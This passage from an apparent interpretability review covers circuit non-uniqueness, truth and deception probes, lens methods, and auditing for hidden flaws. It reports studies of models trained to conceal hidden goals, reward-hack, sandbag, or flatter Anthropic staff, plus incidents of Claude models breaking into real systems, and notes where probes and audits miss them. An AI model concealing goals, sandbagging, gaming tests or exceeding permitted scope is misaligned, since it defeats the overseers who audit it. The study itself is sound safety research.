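The premises are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic, though real computers round numbers. The third can fail for some output layer designs. The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, on the indirect-object task from the GPT-2 circuit. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. When $\phi$ was a reversible eight-layer neural network, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The theorem does not cover these models, because its fifth premise is false for them. Their result shows that a perfect score can come entirely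 from the map.

In a further experiment, the test sentences contained only names that were absent from $\phi$'s training data. The match failed for the random 410-million-weight model but stayed perfect for the trained one. The map for the random model had probably memorised facts about particular names. Testing on new material therefore restores much of the distinction between trained and random models, which the theorem puts in doubt.

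*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical reply, accepts the theorem. It even accepts that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because the map gives a researcher full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But it argues that such a match lacks explanatory value, since people usually want an explanation to predict what happens in untried cases. For example, a child might judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and then whether those two verdicts agree. If the child really uses a general procedure of comparing and then comparing the results, it should also work when up and down arrows replace the faces. A map fitted only to faces gives no prediction about arrows. For explanations that predict new cases, the paper proposes restricting maps to the way the system itself handles information, and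 it mentions linear maps as one candidate.

Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some features are not linear, such as a circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models. A strict limit on $\phi$ may hide such structure, while a loose one allows spurious matches. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit.

### Rival groups in language models

Cammarata's essay arguing that most neurons are readable includes a demonstration with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B normally answers "Scar", but answers "Simba" with 18 neurons removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested whether such a group is unique, using three smaller models and different neurons. For each two-step question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step asked alone ("Who is the main character of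 The Lion King?"). This usually made the model prefer the answer to the first step, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 questions) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the threshold after seeing some of the results. Many different small changes can switch a low-confidence answer. The result is good evidence against calling a group indispensable, but it doesn't show that the model contains two separate mechanisms.

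Circuits can also contain different connections but work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later "A B C" and should continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search on similarly common tokens, yet connections found at one level of frequency also helped at the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests distinguished the two mechanisms. These results suggest that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets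 of connections, and that the model may still have only one mechanism for the task.

### What 7,561 analyses said about one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' "general logic", and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same description of the same model. The analyses again examined indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small. They varied in seven respects: the search objective, the method of switching parts off, the source of replacement activations, the score, the size cutoff, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

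Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement saying which layers dominated it (early, middle or late) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If $p_c$ is the share of analyses that produced statement $c$, the chance that two analyses disagree is roughly

$$F = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2.$$

Mahale set a threshold of 20 percent in advance, and the result was 73.2 percent. The most common conclusion, reached in 41 percent of the analyses, was that a distributed circuit in the early layers does the task. The next most common, reached in 28 percent, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does it. Standardising the score, which was the most influential choice, still left 59 percent of pairs in disagreement.

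This result depends a great deal on whether the program kept size when it simplified each circuit, but hardly at all on where it set the boundaries between size classes. $F$ stayed between 70 and 77 percent when those boundaries moved.

| What the statement covers | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73 percent |
| Layers only | 57 percent |
| Layers only, comparing circuits of equal size | 27 percent |

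The last figure is still above the threshold, but it combines very different cases. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections, and these disagreed with one another on about 45 percent of pairs. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed, but neither did random circuits of that size, so their agreement is uninformative. The smallest circuits also got only about 51 percent of the sentences right, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names. Part of the disagreement is therefore among circuits that barely do the task and would fail any serious test of faithfulness. Size may also partly explain the disagreement between early and late layers, if a tiny circuit keeps the last steps of the computation and a huge one includes everything before them.

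Mahale rejects the idea that these circuits are interchangeable, because knowing which sentences one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right. This is less striking for the largest circuits, which are right about 95 percent of the time and agree on 92 percent of sentences, so they differ only in where their few errors fall. Makou and colleagues also kept the search method constant, whereas Mahale varied it, and the two studies used different tasks. Mahale's result shows that an analyst's choices can change the resulting explanation. The 73 percent figure is not an estimate for the field, because it comes from one model and one task, and more than half the analyses yielded no circuit. The circuits also disagreed less often than random circuits of the same size, so they carry some information.

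### Reporting, narrowing or accepting the set

Researchers can respond by reporting the whole set of explanations instead of choosing one. Mahale proposes that anyone who offers an explanation should list the defensible analyses and say what share of them support it. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. A claim that holds across the whole set avoids this objection. But each added option multiplies the work, and the set includes only the explanations that someone thought to generate, which in a large model can't be all of them.

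Researchers can also narrow the set of explanations by adding assumptions, such as admitting only linear maps, preferring the sparsest circuit, or requiring stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026), for instance, seeks guarantees against the common problem that swapping in equivalent examples produces a substantially different circuit. Even if an assumption leaves only one explanation, that explanation may not be true, and some assumptions leave several. In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, preferring sparse or simple explanations still left more than one.

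Some assumptions can at least be checked. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few concepts. They prove that, under stated conditions, it recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs, and researchers can predict this failure from the theory.

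The third option is to accept several explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and on this view researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it serves their purpose. This works well for descriptions at different levels, but it helps less with the conflicting explanations of the XOR networks, which served the same purpose at the same level. A pragmatist might reply that either explanation will do if researchers can use it to predict and control the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues object that rival explanations can agree on the test cases and then make different predictions on new inputs, where safety claims depend on them most.

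### Uses that need a unique answer

How much of an explanation has to be unique depends on what it is used for. The first three rows below are based on a classification by Joshi and colleagues, and the others follow from the cases above.

| Use | What the evidence must settle |
|---|---|
| Flagging harmful requests with a probe | That some simple readout separates them, whatever the individual features mean |
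| Steering a model towards politeness | Which group of dimensions carries politeness |
| Editing one stored fact | Which individual element holds that fact |
| Predicting behaviour on a new kind of input | That all surviving explanations make the same prediction there |
| Removing an ability by deleting a circuit | That no other part can take over |
| Telling a regulator how a system decides | That analysts with defensible methods reach the same statement |

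Even the strictest of these uses rarely requires a unique circuit. If a regulator asks whether a lending model relies on an applicant's postcode, two analysts can find different connections and still agree on the answer, as long as the circuits that survive testing either all use the postcode or all leave it out. There may be no single answer, however, about which layers produce the decision.

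## Claims that one internal variable governs a behaviour

A claim can concern a single direction and still range over a whole network. "A single direction decides whether the model refuses a request" implies that the network relies on this direction wherever refusal is at stake. Arditi and colleagues made the claim well known in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It asserts four things:

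- A researcher can read off from the direction whether the model will refuse.
- Changing the activations along the direction changes whether the model refuses.
- Reading and changing both work across contexts, including on requests unlike those in the study.
- The change affects little else that the model does.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe is accurate but steering (adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations) does not reliably change behaviour. Steering that works on the tested requests may also fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals).

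Of the claims that one internal variable governs a behaviour, researchers have tested those about truth most thoroughly, partly because a direction that always separated true statements from false ones would make a good lie detector.

### The search for a truth direction

Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in activations without telling the probe which answers were right. They turned each question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "yes" and $x^-$ ending in "no", and trained a probe $p$ with outputs between 0 and 1 to minimise

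$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The bracketed term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every answer. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, probes that track many properties other than truth also minimise this quantity. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" whenever the question mentions an animal, and the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general version of this objection. As *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarises it, for every probe of this kind there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss. Even a probe that looks accurate may track how widely people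 hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think, rather than truth.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple, unambiguous statements labelled true or false. In large models, the activations for true and false statements separated along a line, and larger models had a more abstract direction that worked across topics and sentence structures. Pushing activations along such a direction made the model more likely to call a false statement true. This is evidence that the direction can be used to read and change whether a model treats a statement as true, and that it transfers to some extent, though only for plain factual statements.

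Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is not detecting truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions their conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe.

### When a concept takes two directions

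The layer turns out to matter as well. Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that truth occupies two dimensions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. Among affirmative sentences, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$, so that is what a probe trained on them learns. Among negated sentences they differ along $t_G - t_P$. The probe's score on those separates true from false by an amount proportional to

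$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, this is negative and the probe gets negated sentences backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, observed this in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 (chance is 0.5), meaning they almost always scored false sentences as truer than true ones. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent. In the middle layers, $t_G$ became dominant and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

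A researcher studying one model could report a universal truth direction, a two-dimensional truth subspace or a failure to generalise, depending on the layer they chose. The number of dimensions also affects interventions, because deleting $t_G$ at layer 12 would leave $t_P$ in place. If the model still answered correctly, it might be using $t_P$.

### How far truth and deception probes transfer

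The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained did not transfer to every task, even at a good layer. A probe trained to check counts over lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was partly available, but the first probe could not detect it. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also made the best direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The tested models had 2 to 9 billion weights, and larger models may behave more uniformly.

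*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and a wider range of statements. The researchers wrote or adapted statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically ("I told the jury the correct information" counted as true). Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the rest, but they did not transfer to sycophantic lies, on which they scored only about 0.55. To produce these lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time including a supposed expert's preferred answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to that answer.

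A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on every kind. A common direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly, since training on one kind of statement may pick out a direction that works only for that kind. But the joint probe doesn't prove that the model uses a common direction, because a classifier with thousands of dimensions can combine several unrelated directions into one.

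Deception probes face the same difficulty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on ten datasets of actual lies.

| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
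| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row overstates the method's performance, because the researchers chose the best performer for each dataset after seeing the test results. On one dataset, where a model under pressure contradicts facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests the activations differ between lies and honest answers in every dataset, though some of the difference may come from quirks of each dataset.

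Training probes on more varied examples helps. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, in which the context shows whether the model's last statement is false. They then tested probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to separate these false denials from true denials of goals that the model did not have. They scored between 0.90 and 0.997 on five versions, just above 0.8 on two and 0.63 on the last. Reading the text would not have been enough, because the same denial could be true for one version and a lie for another.

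These results are stronger evidence that models can be monitored for lying than that a single variable represents truth. The best probes were small transformers that read many layers and tokens at once, so they could combine many separate signals. A much simpler check did about as well here. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. This check had a median score of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

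### True, believed or expected

A probe that separates true from false statements may be tracking what is true, what people generally believe, or what the current speaker would say. These three match on ordinary facts, so determining which one the probe tracks requires testing it on statements where they differ.

Ying and colleagues told a model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user then expects false statements, Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. A probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0 on this test, and a probe that tracks whether the model goes along with the user's expectations should score close to 1. The ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither reading. They may track a mixture of the two, or the instruction may move the activations into a region where the probes no longer work.

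*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tests for popular belief by comparing falsehoods that people of a particular era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. So the model distinguishes "people believed this then" from "this is true", at least for those statements. According to the study, however, truth probes may still be responding to coherence or likelihood.

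Other experiments suggest that the readout follows the model's current position more than the facts:

- *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines models that researchers had trained on invented facts. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes often read the invented facts as true.
- *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) shows that truth probes help predict whether a model will take back a wrong answer, which a measure of the model's own belief should do.
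- In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model plays a spiritual guide who ends up claiming to be a god. Its readings on general questions stay roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation they reverse, so that factual answers look non-factual.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the same question under different personas. One of their models recommends a fictional cloud provider to business customers, behaves normally with users of the free service, and denies this goal to everyone. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials made to business customers but only 2 percent of those made to free users, with false alarms on 2 percent of honest answers in each case. A reading taken under one persona is therefore weak evidence about another. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may "believe" that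 it has no such goal. A less striking possibility is that nothing related to the goal is active in that context, so the probe has nothing to detect.

Some probe readings may not even measure what a model believes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applied a probe to statements that were neither true nor false, and the probe classified most of them as true or false with high confidence.

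### What else steering changes

Steering is specific if it changes the target behaviour and leaves other behaviour alone. This is hard because adding $\alpha v$ to the activations shifts the input of every later component that reads along a direction $w$ by $\alpha\, v \cdot w$. If the cosine similarity of $v$ and $w$ is 0.3, the shift is 30 percent of what it would be if they were perfectly aligned. Researchers can only find out whether this matters by measuring behaviour that should stay the same.

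Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along different truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied this ratio by about 1.05 on average. Steering along the general truth direction multiplied it by about 0.93, making the model slightly less truthful. The researchers propose that probes can combine specific directions into a general one, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Both effects are small, and a test on factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

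### The workspace claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a broader claim about how models organise such variables. It argues that a model keeps a small, changing set of concepts in a common format that many of its parts can read. The model uses these concepts to report on its own state and to reason in several steps, while most processing happens outside this set. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a hub that many specialised processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

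Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation inclines the model to say, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on each output number. For layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its last state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 texts. It is meant to remove whatever a concept is doing in one particular text and keep its general tendency to be put into words. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies that last step directly,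 without $J_\ell$.

The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use to intervene on the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

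The "spider" direction might contain a little of the "8" direction. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, finds this persuasive. The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B gave less clear results, since the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

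If the model represents a concept in a common format, one swap should work for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent, and it did. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. This is good evidence that some concepts are shared between tasks, but it falls well short of showing that the model uses one representation wherever a concept matters.

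Another experiment tested whether these directions have a special role. The researchers located each intermediate concept without the lens, then split its representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, against 28 percent for the remainder. When the researchers held the lens part at its normal values, swapping the remainder changed the answer only 6 percent of the time, so most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the lens directions later in the network.

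The workspace study also has the clearest evidence on specificity. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model therefore encodes the passage's language in more than one usable form, and the lens direction governs only some of the behaviour that depends on the language.

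Deleting the ten strongest lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced two-step reasoning almost to zero but left sentiment classification nearly intact. The researchers call the surviving abilities "automatic" and suggest that the word could be defined to mean independent of the workspace. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would then be true by definition, so it can be tested only if someone decides beforehand which tasks are automatic.

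The reviewer concludes that models have a working memory of this kind and that the lens gives approximate access to it. The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and the reviewer expects it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly. The reviewer gives less weight to experiments in which the model writes long answers after an intervention, because the intervention may only stop the model from writing a particular word.

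### What later lenses corrected

The original lens shows little readable content in roughly the first third of a model. The workspace study left open whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* favours the second explanation. Errors build up as the sensitivities pass backwards through many layers, so the R-lens simplifies that calculation, for instance by treating the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant. On a question about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the original lens only at layer 14. The early "Japan" could merely reflect an association with sushi, but deleting R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than deleting the original ones in nearly all the models tested. Readouts did not improve in the smallest models.

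Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, corrected the averaging in the original lens, which gives every position equal weight even though some are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines these using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. It also adopts the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Such tests use questions whose intermediate steps the researchers already know, so the tests are better at detecting concepts the lens misses than concepts it reports falsely.

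Whether the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the original lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, even with 150 texts instead of 30. The reviewer's replication on Qwen worked with only 25 texts, so a shortage of text probably doesn't fully explain the failure on GPT-2.

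## Claims that a network lacks something

When a lens shows no trace of a concept, the model may not represent the concept, or the lens may have missed it. Claims such as "this model has no hidden goal" raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they cover every part of the network and every input it might receive. Even a thousand harmless findings don't prove such a claim, because one confirmed case of the model pursuing a hidden goal would refute it, and that case could turn up in the next component or prompt examined.

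Regulators have begun to ask for evidence that a model lacks certain properties. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argue that tests of a model's outputs can't supply this evidence. A model that conceals a goal during testing can produce the same transcripts as a model without the goal, and identical transcripts can't show which model has it. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that some of the evidence must come from inside the model, but they don't think interpretability is mature enough to provide it yet.

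Even a search through a finite list can miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it discovered a fourth in transcripts the scan had left out, and then scanned about 481 million. The larger scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This helped confirm that the scan could detect incidents of this kind, but it doesn't show how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind the scan would miss.

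### The argument from a complete list of features

One plan for proving an absence goes by the name of enumerative safety. Researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of that list, and so guarantee that it will never, for instance, deceive anyone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this "an ambitious dream". Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

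1. The list includes every feature that the model can use.
2. Each label correctly describes what its feature does.
3. Dangerous behaviour always involves at least one feature that is dangerous by itself.
4. The features do the same things after release as they did on the inputs that the researchers examined.
5. No feature on the list is dangerous.

If all five were true, the model would be safe. Researchers could check the fifth by reading the list, but that would establish little unless the other four were also true.

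Existing lists of a network's features are far from complete. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025, the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the list covered at most about 3 percent of Sonnet's.

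A longer list of features is not always more complete. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with excess capacity might list nine, one for each combination. In the extreme, it could list one for every example in its training data. The essay also argues that some of what a model has learned may have no feature of its own. A chess program may always move its knights correctly because many small heuristics work together, with no component that represents the rule. A tendency to deceive could be spread out in the same way, and then even a complete list of features wouldn't contain it.

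A feature's label can be wrong when the texts that activate it most misrepresent its role. The essay's author found features in small Pythia models that, in one circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features seemed to have a narrower role in the texts that activated them most, so a label written from those texts would have missed what they did in the circuit. Seth and Sankarapu also cite evidence that automatically labelled features are poor at detecting deception.

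The third premise is the weakest. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "rootkit/backdoor". A model needs such concepts to follow a spy novel or to help an engineer clean an infected server, so their presence is weak evidence of danger. Harmless features can also combine into a flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models that give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. A feature for "works at Anthropic" and a feature for praise are both harmless, but the connection between them is the flaw. A billion features form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, so nobody could check every connection. Researchers could make the narrower claim that features for deception play no part in producing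 answers to users, but they would need complete circuits for those answers to support it.

The fourth premise is false whenever a model encounters a kind of situation that nobody examined. For example, before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

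In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asked whether people would have to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of a model to rule out deception. In a model with a billion features, understanding 99.9 percent leaves a million unexamined. A commenter on Nanda's post proposed running only the part that people understand, which would remove anything hidden in the rest without anyone having to prove it was never there. One reply was that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of a model they address. Another was that the "understood" part could still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features. Bushnaq's comparison with training compute suggests that the model would also lose much of its ability.

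### Looking for planted flaws

When a search finds no flaw in a network, researchers need to know whether it would have found one that was there. They can test this by planting a flaw and asking investigators who don't know what it is to look for it. The altered network serves as a positive control, which is the laboratory term for a sample known to contain what the test is meant to detect.

The best-known example is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit loopholes in how its work was scored (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and Amodei writes that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Seth and Sankarapu point out that teams with such tools did much better than a team without access to the data, but this comparison doesn't isolate what the tools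 contributed. Investigators also had methods that don't require access to the model's internals, such as having the model write the user's next message or continue raw text outside the chat format. In these modes, a model may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant.

Finding one flaw once is weak evidence that an investigator could find others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had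 one tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tools were behavioural. When a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for raw text continuation, success rose to 58 percent, and similar versions of two other prompting methods reached 52 and 53 percent. Internal tools helped only on some models. On those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, the agent's success rate was on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with internal tools than without them.

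Individual cases show why an informative tool may not help. On a model that argued against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards the topic. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test answers. The features again pointed to the right area, the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made auditing harder, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. A stronger investigator might use the same evidence better.

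This benchmark measures how often investigators find flaws but not how often they accuse a sound model, because every model in it has a planted flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests, and three that did not. It gave some of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart without training the models. It accused all three sound models and one sandbagger and cleared the other sandbagger, so it classified one of the five correctly.

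Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms, and the team found the results hard to trust. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. With so few models and one blue team, the game cannot give reliable error rates, but it suggests that developers can sometimes remove a flaw more easily than they can determine whether it exists.

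### What a clean audit is worth

Let $\pi$ be the chance that a model has a serious flaw before anyone examines it, $d$ the share of flawed models that an audit catches, and $f$ the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a model is flawed even though the audit found nothing:

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

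Suppose that $\pi$ is 10 percent, $d$ is 90 percent and $f$ is 10 percent. Of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed, and 10 of these pass the audit. Of the 900 sound models, 810 pass. So 10 of the 820 models that pass are flawed, or about 1.2 percent, down from 10 percent among all 1,000. An alarm would be less conclusive, since half of the 180 flagged models are sound.

The weak point in this calculation is $d$, because investigators can measure it only on flaws they know about, and real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The table varies $d$ and keeps the other two numbers fixed. Its two middle rows set $d$ to the average success rates from *AuditBench* for the easiest and the hardest group of models.

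| Share of real flaws that the audit catches | Flawed models that pass, per 1,000 audited | Chance that a model that passed is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 | 1.2 percent |
| 51.3 percent | 49 | 5.7 percent |
| 22.2 percent | 78 | 8.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 | 10 percent |

In the last row, the audit flags flawed and sound models equally often, so a clean result does not change the probability that a model is flawed. The middle rows are only illustrative, because *AuditBench* includes no sound models, which are needed to estimate $f$, and because a developer would use several tools together.

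Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its representations, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Planted flaws could also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that decided to underperform for reasons of its own might reveal the decision in its written reasoning.

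A second audit helps only if it catches flaws that the first one misses. If the two audits' errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.14 percent chance of being flawed. If the second audit misses every flaw that the first one missed, the chance is about 1.4 percent, the same as after one audit. This is the best argument for combining internal and behavioural methods. Nanda values interpretability as a "de-correlated signal" that may be right when other methods are wrong, even if it is not very accurate by itself.

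### Internal evidence in system cards and incident reports

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had judged very low. Because this claim is relative, it can be true even if the earlier judgement was too favourable.

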